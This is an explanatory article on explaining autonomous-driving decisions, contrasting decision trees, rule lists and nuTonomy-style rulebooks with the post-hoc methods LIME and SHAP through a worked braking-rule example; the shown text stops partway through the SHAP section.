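# Decision trees and rule-based systems versus LIME and SHAP for explaining autonomous systems

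## What has to be explained in an autonomous system, and what are the two ways of doing it?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a mobile robot, that observes its surroundings and acts without a person choosing each action. Much of its software now consists of neural networks, which are functions with millions of numbers (parameters) that training adjusts using recorded or simulated data. Nobody can read the reason for a particular stop or swerve from these parameters, even though the network may drive well. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to supply the reason.

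Engineers can explain an autonomous system's decisions in two ways. They can make the decisions with a model people can read, such as a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules. Or they can keep the opaque network and apply a separate method afterwards, such as LIME or SHAP, which both feed the network altered inputs and record how its output changes. Which approach is practical depends a good deal on the part of the machine that needs explaining.

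### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual design of a self-driving car, which is a chain of steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation step places the car on a map. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity. Prediction forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's trajectory, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

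*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 84 publications, divides planning into mission planning (the route through the road network), behaviour planning (the manoeuvre that suits the traffic) and motion planning (the exact path, free of collisions and comfortable to ride). The question "why did the car move left?" may therefore be about the route, the choice to overtake or the exact path.

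A chain makes faults easier to locate, because a person can inspect what each link passes to the next. But an error in one link can also cause errors in later ones. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a crash. Information is also lost between links. An object detector, for example, typically passes on only a box and a label.

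In the end-to-end alternative, one network does most of this work, turning raw sensor data into driving commands. The idea dates back to at least 1989, when the network in ALVINN, a road-following vehicle, took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 intermediate units and output a turn curvature. Newer systems apply the idea at a larger scale. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi alongside Tesla as companies taking this approach.

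However, "end-to-end" covers more than one design. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term overloaded, since many such systems keep their internal structure and train all the parts towards the final driving behaviour. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses "modular end-to-end" for these systems, in which perception, prediction and planning remain recognisable stages.

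Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, belongs in this middle ground. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes three jointly trained modules: a fast one that picks out objects, a slower vision-language model that interprets the whole scene, and a decoder that combines the two into an action. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects the pure pixels-to-steering design because people cannot easily see how it reaches a decision. The company has added a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Axios points out that this position also favours a company with Waymo's head start. The added layer can veto a bad trajectory, but it does not explain the trajectories it lets through.

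Modules also don't guarantee that people can understand the data passed between them. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's object module probably outputs a string of numbers for each object, in a format learned during training, rather than attributes chosen by a programmer. If so, an engineer could check whether the module found every pedestrian but not know what else the numbers encode.

### Pixels in perception, named quantities in planning

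The inputs at the two ends of the chain differ greatly in size. Waymo (2026) describes a main camera sensor that captures 17 million pixels per frame, and Waymo (2024) put the full set at 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. A single pixel means nothing to a person, so an explanation of perception has to highlight regions of the image, for example with a heat map of the parts that most influenced the output.

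A planner can work from far less. Farama Foundation's *Observations*, the documentation of a highway-driving simulator for research, gives a default input of 25 named numbers, five for each of five vehicles: whether the vehicle is present, two coordinates for its position and two for its velocity. The simulator can also supply a stack of four greyscale images of 128 by 64 pixels, or 32,768 numbers for the same stretch of road. The named numbers can be used to write a rule such as "if the car ahead is less than 20 metres away, slow down". A rule about the brightness of pixel 4,012 would be just as exact, but it would mean nothing to a reader.

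This is why readable trees and rules mostly appear in planning, while neural networks dominate perception. Some researchers apply trees to images by translating the images first. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes work by Sieusahai and Guzdial in which a tree for a video game receives the figures on the screen and their coordinates instead of the image. This makes the tree readable, but it can't use anything the translation misses.

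### Who asks, and when

In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) sort the people who want explanations into three groups: end users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. Four examples show how much their needs differ.

An engineer works after the drive and has logs and the time to study them. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* that debugging requires much more informative explanations than a lay user would want. Starting from one odd stop, the engineer needs to find out in what other situations the car would do the same.

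A safety driver, who sits in the car ready to take over, may have only seconds to react. MIT News gives the example of a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle, so that someone inside may have to act rapidly. An explanation that arrives after the manoeuvre is too late for that, but it can still help if it teaches the driver when to expect the next failure. This role exists only where the automation relies on a human fallback. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that nobody has to stay ready at the two highest of the industry's automation levels.

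Passengers have no controls to operate and usually no technical training. When the car does something they did not expect, a plain one-sentence explanation during the ride is often enough.

The accident investigator comes last, perhaps months later, and needs the most exact account of a single event. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem" of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no eyewitnesses. The investigator has to reconstruct the cause from what the vehicle recorded, including the objects it detected and the road rules and signs it acted on. A plausible but wrong explanation might do a passenger little harm, but it could lead an investigator to blame the wrong party.

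### A braking rule

A small example makes the remaining terms concrete. Consider a car with a single decision, to brake or not. It brakes if a pedestrian is in its path (P), or if the gap to the vehicle ahead is short (G) and the car is closing that gap fast (S). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule is

f = P OR (G AND S)

and it has eight possible inputs.

| Pedestrian in path (P) | Gap short (G) | Closing fast (S) | Output f |
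|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no braking) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (no braking) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (no braking) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (brake) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (brake) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (brake) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (brake) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (brake) |

The decision to explain is in the seventh row, where P=1, G=1 and S=0. A pedestrian is in the path, the gap is short, the car is not closing it fast, and the car brakes.

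P, G and S are outputs of perception, which may be wrong about the road. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner receives P=0, and "no pedestrian in path" correctly explains the planner's behaviour even though a pedestrian is there. This limit applies to every explanation of a planner, whichever method produces it.

### The two ways, in exact terms

The function f is a policy, which maps what the system observes to the action it takes. In a car, the policy is in the planner, which chooses the path and speed, or in an end-to-end network that also does the planner's job. Saulières also describes random policies, which assign a probability to every action for each observation.

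The model f is intrinsically interpretable because anyone can read its formula and follow it to its output. Kuznietsov and colleagues require such a model to be simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both the output and the process that led to it. They warn that a system made only of readable parts can still be too large to trace. A tree with ten thousand branches, for example, is no easier to follow than many networks. They also doubt that a readable model alone will win the trust of most of the people concerned, because studying it takes effort and expertise.

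Suppose a neural network produces the same table of eight outputs, but with only parameters in place of the formula. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the network's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the network. The method usually needs only to submit inputs and read the outputs, so it works on almost any model, but its account may not match the process that produced the output.

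Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the braking in row seven, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, here all eight rows. Writers on driving sometimes use these terms loosely. Atakishiyev and colleagues, for instance, count the reasons for a mid-journey change of route as a global explanation, although the change is a single decision.

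Many post-hoc methods build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original either everywhere or only near one input. For example, the surrogate "brake if P or G" agrees with f in seven of the eight rows and fails in the third, where the gap is short but steady and the road is clear of pedestrians. Its output fidelity, the share of inputs on which it matches the original's output, is therefore 87.5%. That figure depends on which inputs one counts. Row three describes ordinary driving in dense traffic, and if it made up 40% of the recorded moments, the surrogate's fidelity on that recording would be 60%.

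Faithfulness is a stricter requirement, because the explanation must identify what actually produced the output. Suppose that in a set of recordings, a pedestrian is in the path exactly when crossing stripes are visible on the road. A network with camera input could learn to brake for the stripes. A surrogate that tests for pedestrians would then match the network at every recorded moment, with an output fidelity of 100%, and still give the wrong cause. The error would show only if the network braked at an empty crossing, or failed to brake when someone stepped into the road where there were no stripes. High output fidelity is therefore evidence of what the network does on the tested inputs, but only weak evidence of why. An intrinsically interpretable policy avoids this problem because the system runs the same procedure that people read.

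### Three uses of a tree

A decision tree applies a sequence of tests to the input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches a leaf that holds an action. Papers on autonomous systems use such trees in three different ways, and a diagram of the tree doesn't show which one is meant. A simple way to tell is to ask what would happen on the road if someone deleted the tree.

If the tree drives, the car has no other policy. The tree learned the task directly and its leaves issue the commands, so a bad branch is a driving fault. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), found ten works of this type, four of which did not aim for interpretability.

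In other systems, a network drives and the tree imitates it. The tree is then a global surrogate, and deleting it would not change how the vehicle drives. Saulières counted 17 works that train a tree to copy an opaque policy, a step called distillation, which makes the tree the most common form of surrogate in that literature. A bad branch in such a tree misdescribes the network, and output fidelity measures how often the tree's output matches the network's. Engineers may also replace the network with the tree after distillation, in which case the tree's fidelity to the network matters less than how well it drives.

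The narrowest use of a tree is to explain a single decision of the network. Developers fit the tree only to inputs close to the case in question, such as small variations on row seven, so it isn't guaranteed to match the network on other inputs. Examples from driving are scarce. Omeiza and colleagues describe work by Nahata and colleagues that comes close, a tree technique for a model that estimates collision risk. The technique explains why the model gave a particular estimate and what would have to differ for the estimate to change.

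## How do decision trees and rules explain their own decisions?

A decision tree explains a decision by showing the tests that led to the leaf, and a rule explains it by showing the conditions that made the rule apply. Even when the tree or rule is the policy itself, the explanation can be longer than necessary or rest on a badly chosen test, usually because of how someone built the tree or wrote the rule.

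### Growing a tree one split at a time

Most decision trees come from a greedy procedure, which takes the best next step without looking further ahead. The classic example is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. As Upadhya and Cohen (2025) describe in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, such a procedure starts with all training examples in one group and tries every available test. It keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, then repeats the search inside each group.

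A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity,

Gini = 1 − Σ p_c²

where p_c is the share of the group's examples that have label c. It is 0 when all labels agree and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by their size.

The earlier braking rule is f = P OR (G AND S), where P means a pedestrian is in the path, G means the gap is short, and S means the car is closing it fast. Suppose a car records 100 moments on a busy shopping street, where people mostly cross between queueing vehicles.

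| P | G | S | Moments | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | no braking |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | no braking |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | no braking |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | brake |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | brake |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | brake |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | brake |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | brake |

The car brakes in 34 of the 100 moments, so the impurity before any split is 1 − 0.34² − 0.66² = 0.449. Testing G splits the moments into a short-gap group of 36, where the car brakes in 32, and a long-gap group of 64, where it brakes in two. Their impurities are 0.198 and 0.061, and the weighted average is 0.36 × 0.198 + 0.64 × 0.061 = 0.110. The same calculation gives 0.203 for P and 0.432 for S, so CART tests G first.

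In the short-gap group, P scores 0.167 and S scores 0.178, so the tree tests P next. In the long-gap group, P separates the two actions perfectly. The finished tree tests G, then P on both sides, and then S only if the gap is short and the path is clear of pedestrians. It has five leaves and makes no errors.

If the gap were a distance in metres, CART would also have to choose a threshold. The candidate thresholds are normally the midpoints between neighbouring values in the data, so the one in the finished tree depends partly on which distances the car recorded.

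### Trees and rule lists with a proof of optimality

A tree that tests P first, then G, then S makes the same decisions with four leaves. CART missed it because G looked better at the first step. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that greedy methods also give no way of knowing how far a tree is from the best one. Their algorithm, GOSDT, searches for the tree that minimises

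R = loss + λ × number of leaves

where the loss is, for example, the share of wrong decisions, and λ is a penalty that the developer sets. With λ = 0.01, the greedy tree costs 0.05 and the four-leaf tree 0.04. GOSDT doesn't have to build every possible tree to prove that nothing is cheaper. It calculates a lower bound on the cost of each unfinished tree, and discards the tree with all its extensions once the bound reaches the best cost found so far. In the example, any tree with five leaves costs at least 0.05, so the search can drop it without counting its errors.

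The proof shows only that a tree is optimal for the chosen objective. If λ is raised to 0.05, the perfect four-leaf tree has a total penalty of 0.20, while the single test "brake if the gap is short" makes six errors and has a penalty of 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. The single test is now the optimal tree, even though it fails to brake for a pedestrian in two of the 100 moments. A developer can avoid this by setting weights in GOSDT that penalize missed braking more than needless braking.

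Some solvers save time during data preparation by forbidding thresholds between neighbouring examples with the same label. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set with two features on which this shortcut lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. A solver that uses the shortcut would still certify its tree as optimal, but the certificate would cover only the trees that the shortcut allows.

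The gain over greedy methods can be large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with nine for Monk 2, a classic test problem.

Rule lists have a similar history. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies decides. The braking policy becomes:

1. If a pedestrian is in the path, brake.
2. Otherwise, if the gap is short and the car is closing it fast, brake.
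3. Otherwise, do not brake.

Every rule list has an equivalent tree and vice versa, but the list is often more compact. According to *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), rule lists can express strictly more than trees of the same size, where a list's size is the number of conditions in its longest rule and a tree's size is its depth. The rules above have at most two conditions each, but any tree for this policy needs three tests on its longest path.

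*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list that can be built from a given set of candidate rules. For problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, it generally found the best list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. On criminal records from Florida, its lists predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool. One list had only three rules and a default prediction.

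Finding optimal trees is much harder, and most later work has tried to make the search faster. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a more complex model to guide GOSDT's search. On two data sets, this combination generally reached the same accuracy faster than a commercial optimal-tree product. Upadhya and Cohen name two newer methods, SPLIT and DPDT, that produce nearly optimal trees. Recent papers on exact methods include *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) and *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026).

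### Rules that people write

A rule list applies its rules in order, so to understand a later rule, the reader has to remember that the earlier ones did not apply. A rule set has no order, so each rule holds on its own. This makes individual rules easier to read, but two rules can require different actions at the same time. For example, "brake for a pedestrian in the path" and "proceed on green" conflict when someone crosses in front of the car against the light.

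Traffic law contains many such conflicts, and engineers who want a car to follow it have to settle them. They also have to turn the law's words into numbers, as *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does for parts of the UK Highway Code. Its check for safe following, for example, records a violation when a candidate action would leave less than a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, which varies with driving conditions.

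In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled conflicts between rules. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the time spent above 45 km/h, so that a car forced to break the limit does so as briefly as possible. The rules also have priorities. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and considers a lower rule only if they tie on all the higher ones.

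Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car cannot stop in time. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or swerve across a double solid line. Avoiding collisions ranks higher, so the car swerves. The explanation is the highest-ranked rule on which the chosen and rejected trajectories differ.

In another of the paper's examples, a car can squeeze past an obstacle within its lane, or leave the lane and keep a safe clearance. It squeezes past if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and leaves the lane if clearance ranks higher. In a third example, the only way around the obstacle leads into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. People may well disagree with that ranking, but they can dispute it because it is written down.

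A fixed ranking of rules doesn't suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to put making progress above staying on the correct side of the road. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that attaches layers of exceptions to each base rule. A monitor can then report both that a violation occurred and whether it was justified.

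Learned and written rules have different sources of error. Errors in a learned rule can come from missing cases and coincidences in its data. If the car in the example had never recorded a pedestrian at a long gap, CART would not have learned to test for one there. Collecting more data can fix this if somebody notices that those cases are missing.

Mistakes in written rules usually lie in the wording, the threshold or a missing exception. According to the appendix to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), one of its 25 rules, for lane selection, is a placeholder that no trajectory can violate, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive instead of any legal or safety requirement. A reader who sees only the name "lane selection" in an explanation would wrongly assume that the rule checks the car's choice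 of lane.

A correct rule can also fail because the planner applies it over too short a time horizon. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that overtakes a long truck as it approaches a traffic sign. Each short stretch of the manoeuvre complies with the rules until the car nears the sign, when it can no longer avoid a violation. An explanation of the last step would name the broken rule but not the earlier decision to overtake.

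Many systems mix written and learned rules. Censi and colleagues suggest using local driving data to learn some quantities, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, while keeping written safety rules at the top of the ranking.

### Reading the path, and what it leaves in

The usual explanation of a tree's decision is its path, which lists the conditions from the first test to the leaf. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's way and the gap is short but not closing fast. In the five-leaf tree that CART grew, the path is "short gap and pedestrian, so brake". This accurately describes what the tree tested, but the car would also have braked if the gap had been long. A safety driver who assumed that both conditions were necessary might expect the car to ignore pedestrians when the gap is long.

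Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, compare paths with a stricter kind of explanation called a sufficient reason. This is a set of conditions that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if dropping any condition would break the guarantee. In the example, the pedestrian alone is a minimal sufficient reason, so the short gap is redundant. Four of the five paths in the five-leaf tree contain a redundant condition.

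| Path | Action | Minimal sufficient reason within the path |
|---|---|---|
| long gap, no pedestrian | no braking | long gap, no pedestrian |
| long gap, pedestrian | brake | pedestrian |
| short gap, pedestrian | brake | pedestrian |
| short gap, no pedestrian, closing fast | brake | short gap, closing fast |
| short gap, no pedestrian, not closing fast | no braking | no pedestrian, not closing fast |

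The smaller tree that tests P first does better, but two of its four paths still contain a redundant condition. For some policies, every tree contains redundant conditions, as Izza and colleagues prove for a function that outputs 1 if any of m features is 1. Whichever feature the tree tests first, a 0 leaves the same function of the remaining features, so the longest path to an output of 1 has m conditions, although the last one alone guarantees that output. If a car brakes for any of 20 hazards, one path must list 19 absent hazards before the one that makes it brake.

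They also measured how common redundancy is, using public data sets and two tree-learning programs. On average, 32.1% of paths contained redundant conditions in trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool, and 46.9% had them in trees from the older ITI. Even in optimal sparse trees published by other researchers, 55% to 75% of paths had them. On Monk 2, the nine-leaf GOSDT tree had redundant conditions in 55% of its paths, compared with 62% for CART's 16-leaf tree. None of this was driving data, so the percentages for a planner may differ.

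A simple algorithm removes the redundant conditions from a path. It drops one condition at a time and checks whether the remaining ones allow a leaf with a different output. If they do, it restores the condition before trying the next. For "short gap and pedestrian", the algorithm drops the gap because the pedestrian condition alone allows only braking leaves. It then keeps the pedestrian condition, because dropping that too would allow a leaf without braking. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees, which had taken an average of 70 seconds to train.

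Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations, though a person can still follow a path with redundant tests to the correct output. A minimal reason can also leave out something important. When a pedestrian is in the path and the car is closing a short gap fast, the pedestrian alone is a sufficient reason to brake, and so are the gap and the closing speed together. The five-leaf tree never tests the closing speed in that case, so its path contains only the first reason. An accident investigator would want both, because the car would have braked even without the pedestrian.

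The choice of tree also affects the path. The four-leaf and five-leaf braking trees make the same decision on every possible input, but they explain the same braking decision differently: one gives "pedestrian" and the other "short gap and pedestrian". *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find such trees and reduce each one to its smallest equivalent form.

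### What trees and rules take for granted

A test in a decision tree is readable only if its input means something to people. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used a tree to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes. They transformed the inputs to remove their link with sensitive attributes. This made the tree's thresholds hard to interpret, so they added a step that translates the thresholds back into the original quantities. A planner that receives learned numbers from its perception module would need a similar translation, but those numbers may not correspond to any original quantity.

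Ordinary trees also separate actions using thresholds on single features, but the boundaries in many driving decisions don't follow such thresholds. Suppose a car should brake when the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is under two seconds. On a chart of gap against closing speed, the boundary is a diagonal line through 20 metres at 10 metres per second and 40 metres at 20. A tree that can test only gap or closing speed has to approximate the line with a staircase.

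For speeds up to 20 metres per second and gaps up to 40 metres, a tree could divide the speeds into ten equal bands and use the best gap threshold in each. It would need 20 leaves and, if the inputs were spread evenly, would still be wrong 2.5% of the time. Halving the error takes twice as many leaves. In the band from 10 to 12 metres per second the threshold is 22 metres, so the tree brakes at 10 metres per second with a gap of 21 metres, although the collision is 2.1 seconds away and the rule's limit is two seconds. The path "speed between 10 and 12, gap under 22" describes the tree's decision accurately, but it doesn't show that the rule depends on time to collision. If an engineer adds time to collision as a feature, one test and two leaves reproduce the rule exactly.

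When nobody has thought of the right feature, an oblique split can help by comparing a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For example, the single test "gap − 2 × speed < 0" captures the diagonal. Upadhya and Cohen warn that such splits become hard to interpret when they combine many features. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) therefore allow only the difference between two features, which a person can often read as a distance. These difference tests mattered a great deal on Atari video games, where no tree with single-feature tests came close to the neural network it imitated. They would not fit the braking example directly, because the speed needs a weight of two. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025) instead allows more complex splits, and presents the first algorithm for finding optimal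 trees whose splits can be curved surfaces.

Upadhya and Cohen propose replacing the threshold with a shape function, a curve over one feature that determines which branch an input takes. On a small artificial data set, two such nodes replaced six ordinary splits. A curve over a single feature can't represent a diagonal boundary, but their version for pairs of features can, and it can be displayed as a heat map. Shape functions make the tree smaller, but each test takes longer to read.

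The last assumption is that the whole model is small enough to hold in mind. Upadhya and Cohen cite evidence that comprehension depends strongly on path depth and the number of leaves. Izza and colleagues include a tree trained on fatal road accident data that has 9,969 nodes and a depth of 60. One of its paths has 48 conditions, of which nine are enough to guarantee the output. Nine conditions are manageable for someone investigating a single decision, but an engineer who wants to know how the model behaves in general still has to understand thousands of other nodes.

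## How do LIME and SHAP explain a model from outside?

LIME and SHAP explain a single output by giving each input feature a number, called its feature attribution, for how much it contributed. Both calculate these attributions from the model's outputs on altered inputs, so the results depend on which alterations they try and how much weight they give each one.

Suppose a neural network computes the earlier braking policy, f = P OR (G AND S), where P means a pedestrian is in the path, G means the gap is short and S means the gap is closing fast. An engineer wants to know why the car braked when P=1, G=1 and S=0.

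### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as patches of similar pixels in an image. It represents the original image as a list of ones, one for each patch, and changing a 1 to a 0 greys out that patch. LIME then takes four steps.

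1. It creates altered versions of the input by switching parts off at random.
2. It translates each version back into the model's own format and records the model's output.
3. It weights each version by its closeness to the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the recorded outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

The simple model g is a local surrogate, and LIME chooses it to minimise

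L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered inputs z. The squared difference penalises the surrogate when its output differs from that of the original model f, and π(z) gives more weight to differences near the original input. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity. In the original method it is infinite if the surrogate uses more than K parts, which forces a short explanation. Finding the best K parts exactly is too hard, so LIME first selects them with Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

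LIME weights each sample z by π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the sample's distance from the original input and σ is the kernel width. A small σ gives all but the nearest samples almost no weight, while a large σ weights all samples nearly equally.

A planner's inputs are mostly numbers, such as distances and speeds, which LIME's public software handles differently from images. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the data. For every new sample, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value within that bin. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature is in the same bin as in the original case, so an explanation might be "the gap being between 10 and 25 metres favoured braking". Two cases whose features all fall into the same bins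 get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ.

### Two widths, two answers

P, G and S are already yes-or-no features, so a sample can keep or flip each one. This gives eight possible samples, one for each row of the policy's table.

With a very wide neighbourhood, all eight rows count equally, so a feature's least-squares weight is the average output when the feature is 1 minus the average when it is 0. The car brakes in all four rows with a pedestrian and in one of the four without, so P's weight is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. It brakes in three of the four rows with a short gap and in two of the four with a long one, so G's weight is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for S.

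With a very narrow neighbourhood, only the case itself and the three samples that differ from it in one feature still matter. Removing the pedestrian stops the braking, but lengthening the gap or making the car close it fast changes nothing. A weighted sum of three features plus a constant has four adjustable numbers, so it can fit these four points exactly, and the only exact fit gives P a weight of 1 and G and S weights of 0.

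The weights for widths in between follow from a result in *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023). Weighting the samples by closeness is equivalent to drawing samples in which each feature independently keeps its value with probability a = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). Changing P changes the output unless G and S are both 1, so P's weight is 1 − a(1−a). Changing G changes the output only if P has flipped to 0 and S to 1, so G's weight is (1−a)². Changing S changes the output only if P has flipped to 0 and G is still 1, so S's weight is a(1−a).

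| Kernel width σ | Chance of keeping a value (a) | P | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| very narrow | close to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These weights describe what happens when a feature goes from 0 to 1. LIME's software for tabular data instead records whether a feature has the same value as in the original case. S is 0 in the original case, so its weight changes sign. In the wide neighbourhood it becomes −0.25, meaning that the steady gap counted against braking.

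*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes both extremes for models in general. The wide extreme gives each feature its average effect over all combinations of the others, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The narrow extreme gives the effect of changing that feature alone. The paper supports the narrow result with an argument and numerical checks but no general proof.

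Both results also assume that LIME does not penalise large coefficients, but the software does so by default, using ridge regression. The penalty has little effect in a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, almost all samples have negligible weight, so the penalty dominates and, as Tan and colleagues show, pushes the attributions towards zero.

The width is also meaningless without the distance measure. Tan and colleagues measure distance by the number of hidden patches. With LIME's default width for images, a sample with 10 of its 20 patches hidden then gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* takes its kernel from the public software, which instead uses the angle between the lists of visible patches in the original image and the sample. That kernel's default setting gives the same sample a weight of about 0.71. With that kernel and 10 to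 25 features, all of LIME's default widths produced almost the same results as an infinitely wide neighbourhood. An explanation that LIME calls local may therefore describe the model's average behaviour over a large region.

*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing LIME's kernel width when the model's true local behaviour is unknown. People usually run LIME because they don't know that behaviour.

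### SHAP: sharing out the difference from a baseline

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) does not require the user to choose a width. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and divides among them the difference between the model's output and its average output.

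Imagine that all three braking features are unknown and someone reveals them one at a time. After each step, the expected output changes, and the feature just revealed gets the credit or blame. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For M features this is

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (M − |A| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(A with i) − v(A) ]

where A runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i. Such a set is called a coalition, |A| is its size, and v(A) is the expected output when only the features in A are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in A come before i. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two.

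To calculate v(A), SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from background data, a set of reference inputs that the user supplies. The table shows v(A) for two backgrounds. In the first, each feature independently has a 50% chance of being 1. The second is the same except that a pedestrian is in the path 1% of the time.

| Known features | Pedestrian in 50% of background | Pedestrian in 1% of background |
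|---|---|---|
| none (the base value) | 0.625 | 0.2575 |
| P=1 | 1 | 1 |
| G=1 | 0.75 | 0.505 |
| S=0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| P=1, G=1 | 1 | 1 |
| P=1, S=0 | 1 | 1 |
| G=1, S=0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

For the first background, the credit of each feature is:

- P: (1 − 0.625)/3 + (1 − 0.75)/6 + (1 − 0.5)/6 + (1 − 0.5)/3 = +0.417
- G: (0.75 − 0.625)/3 = +0.042, because revealing G changes nothing once P or S is known
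- S: (0.5 − 0.625)/3 + (0.5 − 0.75)/6 = −0.083

The three values add up to 0.375, the difference between the base value and the actual output of 1. S counts against braking because a car that isn't closing the gap fast is less likely to brake.

The second background gives +0.825 for P, +0.0825 for G and −0.165 for S, which add up to 0.7425. All three have almost doubled because braking is more surprising on a road with few pedestrians, which leaves more to explain.

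### Why Shapley values and not some other division

Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a base value plus one number per feature. They prove that, for a fixed v, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once.

*Local accuracy* requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. LIME doesn't guarantee this. With a kernel width of 1, its surrogate of the braking policy outputs 0.97 for the case it explains, while the policy itself outputs 1.

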